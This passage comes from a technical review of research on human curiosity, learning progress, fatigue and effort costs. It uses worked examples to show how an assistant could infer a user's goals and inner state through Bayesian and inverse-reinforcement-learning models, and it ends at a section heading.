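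The novelty model predicted more than 40% of individual clicks in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing. Some of that improvement probably has little to do with novelty, because by the fifth round people knew the way to the money and the model has a separate part for seeking money. Comparing versions of the model gives better evidence, since they differ only in their intrinsic reward.

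Modirshanechi and colleagues say their model, which has about 30 adjustable numbers, summarizes thousands of clicks well but may not match how people think. They did not vary how much time or effort exploring took. They also say it is unclear whether their result applies to exploration with no reward at stake, which is the most relevant case for an assistant when someone is just curious.

### Choosing what to study

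Ten and colleagues recruited participants online, paid them only one dollar each however well they did, and analysed data from 382 of them. In each of four activities, participants saw monsters from one family and guessed which of two foods each monster liked. In the easiest activity, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the answer. The second activity added a feature that didn't affect the answer. In the third, the answer depended on two features together. In the fourth, the foods were random, so there was nothing to learn, but nobody told the participants this.

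Participants tried each activity 15 times and then made 250 guesses in any activities they chose. The researchers asked 196 of them to learn as much as possible about all four activities and told them to expect a test. They gave the other 186 no goal. The group with the learning goal spent 37% of its time on the random activity, more than on any other. The free group spent 33% of its time on the easiest activity and 23% on the random one. Even so, 52 people in the free group mastered all three learnable activities, which meant getting 13 out of 15 guesses right.

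The researchers then modelled the value of each activity as a weighted sum:

U = w_PC × PC + w_LP × LP

PC is the share of correct guesses over the last 15 attempts at the activity. LP is the absolute difference between the share correct in the first 10 of those attempts and in the last 9, so the two stretches overlap. A softmax turns the values into choice probabilities, with a parameter τ that works like β in the exercise example.

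Here is one choice worked through with invented records. The participant has got all 15 of the latest guesses right in activity 1, and 13 in activity 2 with one miss early and one late. In activity 3 they got 5 of the first 10 right and 8 of the last 9, which makes 10 out of 15 overall. In activity 4, the random one, they got 5 of the first 10 and 5 of the last 9, or 8 overall. If τ is 5, the formula gives these chances of choosing each activity next:

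| Activity | PC | LP | Seeks progress (w_PC = 0, w_LP = 1) | Seeks difficulty (w_PC = −1, w_LP = 0) | Seeks both (w_PC = −1, w_LP = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, easiest | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 2, easy | 0.87 | 0.01 | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| 3, hard | 0.67 | 0.39 | 67% | 29% | 69% |
| 4, random | 0.53 | 0.06 | 13% | 56% | 25% |

For the person who seeks both, activity 3 is worth −1 × 0.67 + 1 × 0.39 = −0.28, and activity 4 is worth −0.53 + 0.06 = −0.48. If we multiply these values by 5 and apply softmax, this person is about 2.7 times as likely to choose activity 3 as activity 4. The person who only seeks difficulty prefers the random activity, because their formula does not distinguish a hard task from an impossible one.

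The model with both terms fitted people's choices better than a model with either term alone. The researchers compared the models using AIC, which measures misfit and adds a penalty for each adjustable number, so lower scores are better. They left out 17 people who had not mastered any activity. The combined model's average score was 492, compared with 693 for random choice. It was the best model for 71% of the group with the learning goal and 74% of the free group, though it led by at least 2 points for only about 60% of people.

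Ten and colleagues also compared progress-driven people, who mostly chose activities where their performance was changing, with competence-driven people, who mostly chose activities they were doing badly at. Of the progress-driven people, 64% mastered all three learnable activities and 90% mastered at least two. Of the competence-driven people, 35% mastered all three and 71% at least two. The theory predicts this, because the competence-driven people spent more of their time on the random activity. But nobody assigned people to these groups at random. Someone who learns quickly will make visible progress on activity 3, so if they stay there, they will look progress-driven even if they stayed for another reason.

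These results also show less progress-seeking than the paper's title suggests. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on LP was only 0.08 in the free group and 0.06 in the other, with standard deviations above 0.6 in both. Many people must have had negative weights, meaning they tended to leave activities where their performance was changing. The experiment is strong evidence that people's choices are sensitive to progress, but weaker evidence that most people seek it.

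LP is also a noisy measure. It counts any change, including a decline, so that learners can notice when they have started to forget something. But someone guessing at random will have lucky and unlucky stretches, and over 15 guesses these alone produce an average LP of about 0.14. For a person who had mastered every other activity, LP would then be highest in the one activity where no progress was possible.

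Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, found a role for both novelty and progress. Their 55 participants guessed where three cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge, with no reward for guessing well. The researchers defined progress as the drop in error from one guess to the next:

LP = previous error − current error

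Participants were more likely to stay with a character while their guesses were improving. When they switched, they preferred characters they had seen less of and characters likely to bring more progress. Novelty had the larger effect on this choice, but its effect shrank as the game went on. Participants most often named the noisiest character as the one they liked least.

### Why the results differ

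Novelty best explained people's behavior in Modirshanechi and colleagues' experiment, while a mixture of competence and progress did so in Ten and colleagues' experiment, but the two studies compared different sets of explanations. Modirshanechi and colleagues did not test competence. They grouped measures of progress with information gain, and they expect their result to hold for the whole group. Ten and colleagues tried adding familiarity, the opposite of novelty, and found that competence and progress still mattered. They left familiarity out of the main model because an activity in their task is familiar only if the person has often chosen it, so the model would be using earlier choices to explain later ones. Their random activity also offered nothing especially new to look at, whereas the random region in Modirshanechi and colleagues' experiment had 50 pictures.

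Being paid probably matters too. In *Competing cognitive pressures on human exploration in the absence of trade-off* (Alméras, Chambon and Wyart, 2026), the same people did nearly the same task with and without immediate rewards. They drew repeatedly from two options that produced mostly blue or mostly orange shapes. In one condition, each draw of a target colour earned them something. In another, all that counted was their answer to a final question about which colour went with an option, and they couldn't know in advance which colour the question would be about. People favoured the option they were less sure about only in the second condition.

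In a further experiment, 31 participants were told the target colour in advance but were still rewarded only for the final answer. They again sought out the uncertain option. So rewarding every choice seems to suppress information seeking, but people still seek information when the reward comes later. This helps explain why information gain did badly in a search for money, though not why novelty did so well.

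Motives may also change with experience and age. In Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 played an unfamiliar survival game with no score and no stated aim. The researchers measured the variety of situations that each player reached, the information they gained, and their empowerment, which is how much control their actions gave them over what happened next:

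E(s) = max I(S′; A given s)

I is the mutual information between the player's actions A and the next situations S′, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. Empowerment is high when a player has many actions to choose from and each has a different, predictable effect, which is close to what a learner wants from programming. Adults who got further in the game had higher values on all three measures, while children who got further had higher values only on variety and empowerment. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. But anyone who plays well, for whatever reason, will reach more situations and control more of them, so these correlations are weak evidence of what the players wanted. *Perceptual Novelty Drives Early Exploration in a Bottom‐Up Manner* found in experiments that novelty attracted younger children, aged 4 to 6, even when it did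 not reduce their uncertainty.

An assistant should therefore not assume that everyone has the same form of curiosity. Suppose it assumes that everyone seeks progress, and a person in the worked example picks the random activity, a choice to which its model gave a 13% chance. After a few more choices like this, the assistant would probably conclude that the person chooses carelessly or has no interest in learning. An assistant that started with equal probabilities on seeking progress and seeking difficulty would give difficulty an 81% probability after the first choice. It could then, for example, point out that the activity is random and suggest a hard one that people can learn.

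The obvious remedy is to give each person their own weights and treat them as hidden. This takes a lot of data. Ten and colleagues had 250 free choices from each person, but an assistant may see only three or four in a conversation, so its estimate will depend mostly on what it assumed about people in general. Some choices are more informative, such as one between something new and something the person is improving at, but many conversations won't include any.

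The weights also change. In the free group, the average weight on competence was positive, so people tended to prefer what they were already good at. A couple of sentences of instructions were enough to make it negative in the group with the learning goal. In the hedge game, the preference for novelty faded within an average of 74 guesses. The previous section's model of the person kept the goal g fixed throughout a conversation, which is reasonable for "wants to learn recursion" but not for a taste for new or difficult things. It would be better to put that taste in the inner state x, where it can change from one step to the next.

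### Wanting the answer to one question

All five formulas reward a person for a kind of experience, and none includes what the person is curious about. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) argue in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* that this leaves out the most ordinary sense of the word, specific curiosity, which is the desire for a particular piece of information. It is directed at something the person knows they don't know, and it ends when they find out or get distracted. A reader who wonders how a stain got onto a wall in a detective story wants the page that explains the stain. Another unread page would be just as novel but wouldn't satisfy their curiosity.

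The woman with the slow program wants to know whether the cause is A or B, which is 1 bit of information if they are equally likely. Suppose the assistant could instead tell her which of eight equally likely designs her compiler uses, which is 3 bits. An assistant that maximised her information gain would tell her about the compiler, even though she wants to know the cause of the slowness.

A better reward applies the previous section's score for true beliefs to her question, q, alone. S_q is the set of possible answers and s*_q is the true one:

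R_q = log₂|S_q| + log₂ b_H(s*_q)

Facts about compilers then add nothing to the reward unless they bear on the cause. Once she is certain of the true cause, the reward is at its maximum, so explaining it further adds nothing. The formula still has no variable for whether she has the question in mind. Ady and colleagues describe experiments in which people were more willing to click repeatedly or do an extra task for the solution to a puzzle when they were offered it immediately than when they were offered it a day later. If an assistant sends her a thorough answer tomorrow, she may no longer be wondering about the question.

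Other evidence also suggests that people's aims are too particular for one general formula. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024), participants invented 98 games to play in a virtual child's bedroom, such as throwing balls into a bin from a certain place. The researchers translated each game into a short program that could score a player's actions. Five of the 126 different structures in these programs made up nearly half of their content, but half of the structures appeared only once. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that people can make a previously meaningless outcome rewarding because it serves a current goal, although they learn less well from such outcomes than from familiar rewards.

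The objection seems right about what an assistant should aim for once someone asks a question. It also makes the assistant's job easier, because people usually type the question. General rewards are still useful for predicting which activities and questions people will take up next, which an assistant needs to know when it suggests something.

Neither kind of reward quite captures a person who enjoys *being* curious. Ady and colleagues point out that people pick up puzzles and mystery novels because they want to wonder about something. If an assistant named the culprit when such a reader was on page 20, it would raise R_q to its maximum but spoil the book. A programmer who likes puzzles may feel the same about a bug. For them, a hint would be better than being told the cause, even if the bug could teach them nothing new.

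### Having a motive and endorsing it

The people in the 4-franc group knew how to reach the best goal, but some still wandered among the random pictures. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this to scrolling endlessly through videos when there are better things to do. Novelty may well explain both, but it doesn't tell us whether someone who scrolls wants more videos. Some people are glad they scrolled for an hour, while others delete the app the next morning. Nobody asked the people in the 4-franc group whether they were glad they had wandered or regretted it.

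The difference is easier to see in the participants with a learning goal. The researchers had asked them to learn as much as they could, but as a group they spent over a third of their time on the fourth activity, which was random and taught them nothing. If they had accepted the goal, their taste for difficult tasks was working against it, and most of them would presumably have been grateful to hear that the activity was random.

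In the assistant's model, the motive appears in P(a_H | w, x, g), the formula for what the person does, but it need not appear in R(w, x; g), the formula for what is good for them by their own standards. If the person doesn't endorse their desire for novelty, it belongs only in x, like tiredness, because it changes their choices without changing their goal. If they do endorse it, it should also count in the reward. The two versions can predict the same choices, so fitting the choices more closely will not show which is right.

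The assistant has to act differently in the two cases. Suppose someone working on the programming exercise keeps following links to articles about the history of the language. The assistant should offer more links if they are enjoying an afternoon of exploring, but leave the links out or save them for the end if they meant to finish the exercise before dinner. The same person may want to explore on a Sunday and stick to the exercise on a Monday.

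## Modelling fatigue and the cost of effort

Tiredness can also change a person's choices without changing what they want. In the exercise example, it lowered the value of a hint by a fixed amount. The example left out how tiredness builds up, how it wears off and why it makes a hint less attractive.

Suppose three people stop working on a programming exercise at nine in the evening. Ana has been at it for three hours, and each line takes more effort than the last. Ben could comfortably go on, but he wants to save energy for a long drive home. Carla likes hard problems, and only routine work is left. Ana's fatigue makes further effort harder, so it belongs in the inner state x. Ben's goal of not getting too tired belongs in his reward. Carla values effort itself, so her reward includes it. An assistant could help Ana by making the next step easier, Ben by noting where to start tomorrow, and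 Carla by finding a harder exercise.

### The same offer six times

Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021), in *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, modelled people who chose repeatedly between squeezing a handle for credits and resting. The subjective value of working is:

SV = R − (RF + UF) · k · E²

R is the reward and E the effort, both on scales from 2 to 6. The number k is how much the person minds effort when fresh, and has nothing to do with the skill k(x) in the learner's reward. RF is recoverable fatigue and UF is unrecoverable fatigue. Both start at 0.5, so they add up to 1 for a fresh person and make no difference. They then change after every trial:

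After working: new RF = RF + α·E, and new UF = UF + θ·E

After resting: new RF = RF − δ·T_rest, and UF stays the same

T_rest is the time spent resting, and RF cannot fall below 0.5. "Unrecoverable" means only that short rests during the task don't help. Resting is worth 1, and a softmax converts the values of working and resting into a probability of working. β again sets how reliably the person takes the better option.

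Suppose a person gets six identical offers of 8 credits (R = 5) for a squeeze at 48% of their maximum strength (E = 4). The invented settings k = 0.125, β = 1, α = 0.1, θ = 0.02, δ = 0.1 and T_rest = 5 make fatigue build up much faster than it would in a real session.

| Trial | RF | UF | Value of working | Chance of working | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 88% | Works |
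| 2 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 2.04 | 74% | Works |
| 3 | 1.30 | 0.66 | 1.08 | 52% | Works |
| 4 | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 29% | Rests |
| 5 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 1.12 | 53% | Rests |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 2.12 | 75% | Works |

On trial 4, for example, the value is 5 − 2.44 × 0.125 × 16 = 0.12. The reward and k are the same as on trial 1, but the person was very likely to work then and will probably rest now. If they had rested on trial 6 as well, RF would have reached its minimum and the chance of working would have risen to 82%. More rest would not have brought it back to 88%, because the increase in UF was permanent.

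Fatigue multiplies the cost of effort in this model, so it affects hard offers most. On trial 4, the person would still have a 94% chance of accepting the same 8 credits for a squeeze at 30% of their strength. The exercise example also fits the model if a hint has a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Tripling the fatigue raises the cost to 3, so the hint is worth 2 − 3 = −1, the value the tired learner put on it. A smaller hint that took half the effort would cost a quarter as much, or 0.75 for the tired learner. Even if it taught only half as much, it would be worth 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, slightly more than the full solution. A learner who is too tired for one hint might therefore accept an easier one.

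Goals like Ben's can produce the same choices as fatigue. Suppose a fresh person would give up 24 units of value to avoid each unit of unrecoverable fatigue at the end of the evening. One more squeeze adds 0.08 units of this fatigue, which lowers the value of working by 1.92, from 3 to 1.08. They then have the same 52% chance of working as the tired person on trial 3. Enjoying effort can also hide fatigue. If the person on trial 4 enjoyed effort enough to add 0.72 to the value of working for each level of effort, they would work 88% of the time, like a fresh person who didn't enjoy it.

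A rest could help separate the first two cases. It would raise the tired person's chance of working from 52% to 75%, but the person saving energy would stay at 52% because they have no recoverable fatigue.

### What people did in the scanner

Müller and colleagues analysed the choices of 36 people, who did the main task in a brain scanner. On each of 216 trials, they could rest for 1 credit or squeeze for 6, 8 or 10 credits. A squeeze took 30%, 39% or 48% of their own maximum strength, and they had to hold it for 3 seconds out of 5. There were no breaks, so anyone who wanted to rest had to give up credits.

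Before this, each person made 75 similar choices but had to act on only a random 10% of them, so little fatigue could build up. At least 95% of the time, people accepted the offers that would later appear in the main task. The researchers used these early choices to set k and β for each person, then kept both fixed. If someone later began to refuse the same offers, fatigue was the only thing in the model that could account for it.

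People became less willing to work as their total effort grew, particularly when the work offered was hard. They succeeded on about 97% of the squeezes they attempted, so they were mostly turning down work they could still do.

The full model predicted these choices better than six alternatives, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. One alternative let people's preferences about effort change once, before the main task, and then held them constant. Others left out one kind of fatigue, or used a single number for both tiring and recovering. The comparison is good evidence that willingness to work rises and falls within a session, and that these changes have both a quick part and a slow part.

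The slow part is harder to identify. Anything that grows steadily over the session, such as boredom or the feeling of having earned enough, could be mistaken for unrecoverable fatigue. Müller and colleagues argue that bored people would have chosen more erratically, whereas reward and effort still strongly affected choices in the last 27 trials. But a bored person may still be systematic about which squeezes are worth making, and the researchers say they cannot fully rule out boredom.

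People's rated tiredness, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by about one point between the start of the main task and the end of the experiment. It tended to rise more in people with a higher θ, but the correlation was only 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.62. An assistant that had learned a person's θ from hundreds of choices would still be poor at predicting how tired that person would feel.

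We also learn little from the experiment about people like Ben. The offers came in an unpredictable order, so people could not plan around them, and the model has no term for energy saved for later. An earlier grip-force study, *How the Brain Decides When to Work and When to Rest* (2014), distinguishes decisions to rest that react to a state from those based on a prediction. An assistant needs both kinds of decision in its model, because someone who is pacing themselves will stop before they show any sign of fatigue.

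### Ratings after every squeeze

In *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions*, Müller, Milton and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on feelings instead of choices. In three experiments with 41, 40 and 40 people, participants saw an instruction to squeeze or rest on each of 120 trials, so they couldn't avoid fatigue by choosing to rest more often. After each trial, the first group rated how hard it had been and the other two groups rated how tired they were.

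For tiredness, the model adds the two kinds of fatigue to the person's rating at the start:

F = F_start + RF + UF

For perceived effort, it uses:

PE = (γ + F) · E

Here γ is how hard a given force feels to this person when fresh, and E is the force they actually produced. RF and UF now start at 0. If γ is 2 and E is 4, a squeeze feels like an 8 when the person is fresh and a 10 once F has reached 0.5.

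The model with both kinds of fatigue again did best in all three experiments. For the typical participant, it accounted for 88% of the variation in effort ratings, and for 91% and 88% of the variation in ratings in the two tiredness experiments. Some of this fit was easy to achieve. People rated rest trials as almost no effort, and the model assigns those trials an effort of 0 by rule. Tiredness ratings mostly climbed over the session, and people entered each one by adjusting the last, so any steadily rising curve would fit fairly well. The model's advantage over the simpler models is better evidence for it. Müller and colleagues had analysed part of the third experiment's data in 2021, so that experiment is not an entirely new test.

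With fatigue, ratings of how hard the squeezes felt rose by roughly the same amount at every effort level. This doesn't quite fit the formula, which multiplies fatigue by effort and so predicts a larger increase for hard squeezes than for easy ones. But models that added fatigue instead of multiplying it fitted no better.

When people knew that a trial paid more, they rated it as slightly harder in the first experiment and slightly more tiring in the second, although one might expect a good reward to make work feel less tiring. In the first experiment, they also squeezed a little harder than necessary on the trials that paid more. When people learned the reward only after squeezing, it had no detectable effect on their tiredness. If this holds for other kinds of work, an assistant that encourages a tired person with a prize may get more work out of them but leave them more tired.

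### From squeezing to thinking

When an assistant's users are tired, it is usually from thinking. Matthews, Pisauro and colleagues (2023), in *Computational mechanisms underlying the dynamics of physical and cognitive fatigue*, gave 57 people a grip task and 40 others a similar task with mental arithmetic. In the arithmetic task, six numbers appeared one after another, and people added or subtracted each one, then chose the right answer from three options. To rest, they added up six zeros. Everyone rated their fatigue from 0 to 100 on every trial.

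Models with both recoverable and unrecoverable fatigue fitted both tasks best, but the changes from trial to trial were quite different:

| Trial | Average change in fatigue, grip | Average change in fatigue, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | −1.65 | +0.21 |
| Easiest work | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| Middle | +1.06 | +0.31 |
| Hardest work | +2.66 | +0.56 |

Resting clearly reduced fatigue in the grip task but not in the arithmetic task. Rest in the arithmetic task meant adding zeros against the clock, which may not be very restful, so this doesn't show that breaks are useless for mental work. But it does mean that nobody can use the recovery rate δ from a grip experiment to decide how long a programmer's break should be.

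Mistakes also seem to add to fatigue. People got 18% of the arithmetic questions wrong but almost never failed a squeeze. Their fatigue ratings rose more after wrong answers than after right ones, even though they gave the ratings before learning whether they were right. The best model for arithmetic therefore lets errors increase both fatigue and the cost of later effort. The difference in fatigue was only about half a point out of 100, and some of it may have arisen because harder questions are both more tiring and more likely to be answered wrong. But the effect could add up for someone who is stuck on a program and makes dozens of mistakes in an evening.

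The evidence is mixed on whether mental fatigue mainly puts people off hard tasks. In the grip task, people who reported more fatigue became especially unwilling to do hard squeezes. In the arithmetic task, reported fatigue reduced willingness about equally at all levels, although the total effort so far had a larger effect on harder questions. *Fatigue Symptoms Influence Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026) reports a pattern closer to the grip results. People with more severe fatigue were increasingly unwilling to choose mental tasks as the tasks got harder, and fatigue explained their choices better than a diagnosis of depression did. The study found no evidence that they cared less about the reward. However, it compared different people, so it is weaker evidence of how fatigue affects one person during an evening. This matters for the suggestion of a smaller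 hint, because if fatigue puts a learner off all thinking equally, they may turn down the small hint nearly as often as the large one.

There is also no obvious number to use for E. A squeeze at 48% of maximum strength is about equally hard for everybody, but Matthews and colleagues gave everyone the same levels of arithmetic, which some people must have found much easier than others did. According to *Wagers for work* (2024), researchers don't yet know which parts of working memory and mental control are costly. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) distinguishes effort, which is how hard a person is working, from demand, which is a property of the task. An assistant can estimate the demand of an exercise by reading it, but it can't tell from the exercise how hard the person is working.

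### Why thinking might feel costly

For a long time, the usual explanation for mental fatigue was that mental control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. Li, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues (2024) note in *A Meta-Learning Framework for Rationalizing Cognitive Fatigue in Neural Systems* that replication studies and reviews have since challenged this explanation, as have findings that people perform better again when offered more money.

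Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, suggest an alternative. Some mental mechanisms, especially those used for planning and self-control, can serve only a few tasks at once. Using them for one task therefore has an opportunity cost, which is the value of their next-best use. They argue that people experience the mind's calculation of this cost as a feeling of effort, which pushes them to put less into the current task.

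Suppose another half hour on an exercise is worth 3 to someone, and the best other use of their attention is worth 1. If a friend then invites them to a game worth 4, the exercise should start to feel harder, though the person is no more tired than before. Hiding the invitation should make the exercise feel easier again, whereas in Müller and colleagues' model only rest would help. Similarly, someone who just wants the exercise finished gains much less by thinking it through when they can get the full solution by sending an AI assistant one message, so the exercise may feel like more work than it did before they had the assistant.

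*When do we experience effort?* (2026) objects that reading can stop feeling effortful even though the alternative, watching television, is as good as before. A defender could reply that the reading has become more rewarding, which changes the comparison. That seems fair, but it means the feeling doesn't depend on the alternative alone, so an assistant would also have to know how much the person is getting out of the current task.

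Other theories explain fatigue by a cost in the brain. *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting* (Yang and Holroyd, 2026) describes the hypothesis that sustained mental control causes waste products to build up, which discourages people from continuing. Li and colleagues propose that fatigue protects earlier learning, because practising one task for too long can overwrite what the brain has learned about others. They trained a small neural network on several tasks in turn and measured fatigue as the amount it had forgotten about the earlier ones. This fatigue accumulated with time and was lower when the current task's reward was larger, as human fatigue often is. But because they defined fatigue as forgetting, the simulation shows that the idea is workable but not that people get tired for this reason.

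These explanations are compatible. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* (2019) combines energy costs, opportunity costs and limits on processing with a gradual weakening of the brain's control units during long tasks. The theories matter to an assistant mainly because they imply different kinds of help. Someone whose brain needs to recover should take a break, while someone who has something better to do could switch to that instead.

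### When people want the effort

All of these theories treat effort as a cost, and people do usually avoid it. But they also climb mountains and do Sudoku. Inzlicht and colleagues review evidence that effort can add value in two ways. It can make the result more valuable:

Value of result = outcome + weight × effort × outcome

Or it can be rewarding in itself:

Value of effort = reward of effort − cost of effort

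Suppose a working program is worth 4 to someone, they put in 3 units of effort, and the weight is 0.1. Under the first formula, the program is worth 5.2 if they wrote it themselves and 4 if an assistant did. Effort also makes failure worse, so a failed attempt worth −2 becomes −2.6, and this person would want enough help to make sure they succeed. Under the second formula, the work is rewarding whether or not the program ever runs, so the person might not mind spending an evening on a failed attempt.

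There is more evidence that effort makes people value its product than that effort is rewarding in itself. People value furniture more when they have assembled it themselves, and money more when they have earned it. As evidence that effort itself can be rewarding, Inzlicht and colleagues point to people who say they enjoy thinking hard and who need less payment to do it. They also cite experiments in which students rewarded for hard tasks later persisted longer at unrelated ones. *More Effort, Less Fatigue* (2021) links interest to greater effort and less mental fatigue. If that is right, the same person's α may be lower for work that interests them, and an assistant that learned α from dull exercises would tell them to stop interesting work too early.

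Choosing a hard task is weak evidence of enjoying effort. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* (Dreisbach and Jurczyk, 2021) found that most people preferred the easier task. Some people sometimes chose the harder one, partly because their performance suffered less on it than other people's did. Similarly, a programmer may pick a difficult exercise because they find it easier than others do, not because they enjoy effort.

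Much of the value that effort adds appears only after the work is done. Someone can reasonably dread an exercise beforehand and be pleased afterwards to have solved it alone. *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self* (2026) reports that effort made a reward more valuable afterwards when people had worked for themselves, but less valuable when they had worked for somebody else. A person may therefore be happier to be handed the answer when fixing a colleague's program than when fixing their own.

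## Inferring the goal from what a person does

To infer someone's goal from a request for the full solution, an assistant lists the possible explanations, each a goal paired with an inner state, and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule, as in the earlier calculations. Before relying on the results, its designers should simulate people with known goals and test whether these steps recover those goals. They should also check whether the favoured explanation predicts what people do next.

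### The exercise example, step by step

Here is the procedure applied to the exercise example, with new, rounder numbers. The assistant gives goals F and L a probability of 50% each and estimates that 40% of people are tired, whatever their goal. Someone with goal F asks for the full solution 80% of the time. Someone with goal L asks for it 10% of the time when fresh and 60% of the time when tired.

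The person asks for the full solution. An assistant that ignores tiredness and treats every learner as fresh calculates:

P(L) = 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.11

If the assistant allows for tiredness, the chance that a learner asks for the solution is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.30, so:

P(L) = 0.5 × 0.30 / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.27

More data would make the first assistant's mistake worse. If the person asked for the full solution to five exercises in one evening, the first assistant would put the probability of L at 0.003%, while the second would put it at 9%.

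Suppose the designers simulate 100 people with each goal, and the assistant guesses the more probable goal after one message. It guesses F for everyone who asks for the solution and L for everyone else, so it is correct for 80 of the people with goal F and 70 of the learners. Of the 30 learners it misreads, 24 are tired. It misreads 60% of tired learners but only 10% of fresh ones, a difference that its overall accuracy of 75% would not reveal.

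### Offering a choice

Instead of handing over the solution, the assistant could offer a choice between the solution and a hint. Suppose that 70% of the learners who asked for the solution would now take the hint, compared with 20% of the people with goal F. If the person takes it, the probability of L rises from 27% to 57%:

P(L) = 0.27 × 0.7 / (0.27 × 0.7 + 0.73 × 0.2) = 0.57

If they insist on the solution, it falls to 12%.

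The assistant could also wait and watch the next exercise. If the person's tiredness stays the same, a learner who asked for the first solution has a 50% chance of asking for the next one, and a person with goal F has an 80% chance. A second request would lower the probability of L to 19%, and anything else would raise it to 48%. F would remain the best guess either way, so waiting would not correct any mistakes. Offering a choice would correct 21 of the 30 mistakes about learners but would make the assistant misread 16 more people with goal F. Whether the offer is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to spoil a learner's exercise than to delay someone in a hurry.

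The hint also has to be easy enough for a tired person to accept, because 80% of the learners who ask for the solution are tired. If a harder hint appealed to 90% of fresh learners but only 30% of tired ones, seeing someone accept it would raise the probability of L only to 44%.

The designers can then check the model's predictions. It predicts that 63% of people who ask for the solution and then take the easy hint will ask for the full solution to the next exercise. If only 40% of real users did so, at least one of the numbers would be wrong, though the check would not show which.

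Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a general theory of such diagnostic situations. They distinguish two reasons why an observer may be unable to identify a reward function. The first is that two reward functions may differ only in their units, which is harmless because they lead to the same behaviour everywhere. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second is that the situations the observer has seen do not separate two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set up any situation needs only a small number of them to remove this second kind of ambiguity. If the experimenter has to choose from a fixed list, repeatedly picking the situation that should reveal the most works nearly as well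 as possible.

Without such variation, an observer cannot tell how much of an action's appeal is immediate and how much lies in the future. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove this for people who follow a softmax rule and plan ahead. Let v(s) be how good it is in the long run to be in state s, γ how much later rewards count, and λ how random the choices are. Then for any v whatever, this reward produces exactly the observed choices:

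R(s, a) = λ · log P(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. For example, suppose a person chooses a hint over the solution 73% of the time. They may enjoy working from hints, which makes a hint immediately worth 1 more to them than the solution. Or they may not enjoy it, but a hint gives them a 50% chance of gaining a skill they value at 2, while the solution gives them no chance. Their choices on ordinary exercises fit both explanations, but an exercise that nobody could learn anything useful from would distinguish them. Someone who enjoys hints would still choose one 73% of the time, while someone who only wants the skill would choose one 50% of the time. Ten and colleagues used an unlearnable activity to separate progress-seekers from difficulty-seekers in the same way. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two sufficiently different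 environments, or under two different values of γ, determines the reward up to a constant.

### People with mistaken beliefs

In the example so far, learners knew what a hint or a solution would do for them. Inverse rational control drops this assumption. It assumes instead that people do what would be best if their beliefs about the world were correct, and it infers both those beliefs and their rewards from their actions. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) calls such behaviour "rational but not optimal".

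*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) tested an early version of the method on a simulated animal. The animal moved between two boxes where food came and went, and a coloured light on each box gave an unreliable clue about the food. Walking and pressing the button to open a box each carried a penalty. The animal was simulated with false beliefs, such as a 20% chance per step that food would appear in the first box when the real chance was 15%. The test was whether the method could recover the animal's beliefs and the penalties from 5,000 steps of behaviour.

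The method starts with a guess at all of these numbers and works out what the animal would probably have believed at each step. It then adjusts the numbers to make the observed actions more likely, and repeats both stages until the fit stops improving. The estimates were close to the true values, but some of the errors offset one another. The estimated animal was more optimistic about finding food than the original, but also more averse to pressing the button. A new simulated animal with the estimated numbers behaved almost exactly like the original.

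The same trade-off can arise in the exercise example. Suppose two learners each value learning at 4. A hint teaches them what they need 60% of the time, and a full solution does so 20% of the time. The first learner wrongly believes that the solution works 50% of the time, and the effort of working from a hint lowers its value to them by 1. They value the solution at 4 × 0.5 = 2 and the hint at 4 × 0.6 − 1 = 1.4. The second learner has accurate beliefs but is tired, so the effort lowers the hint's value by 2.2. They value the solution at 0.8 and the hint at 0.2. Both learners value the solution 0.6 more than the hint, so with β = 1 both ask for the solution 65% of the time.

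The assistant should tell the first learner how little people learn from reading solutions, but give the second an easier hint or suggest a break. Telling both learners the true figure would also help tell them apart, since the first learner's rate of asking for the solution would drop to 35% and the second's would not change.

Kwon and colleagues extended the method to continuous actions, such as steering, and to an animal whose noisy perceptions the observer cannot see. They trained a single neural network to act well under a range of possible beliefs and rewards, then searched that range for the combination that best explained the behaviour. Like Wu and colleagues, they tested the method on simulated agents that were rational by design. The tests succeeded, so the method can work when its assumptions are true, but people do not always follow their own best plans.

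### People who change their minds

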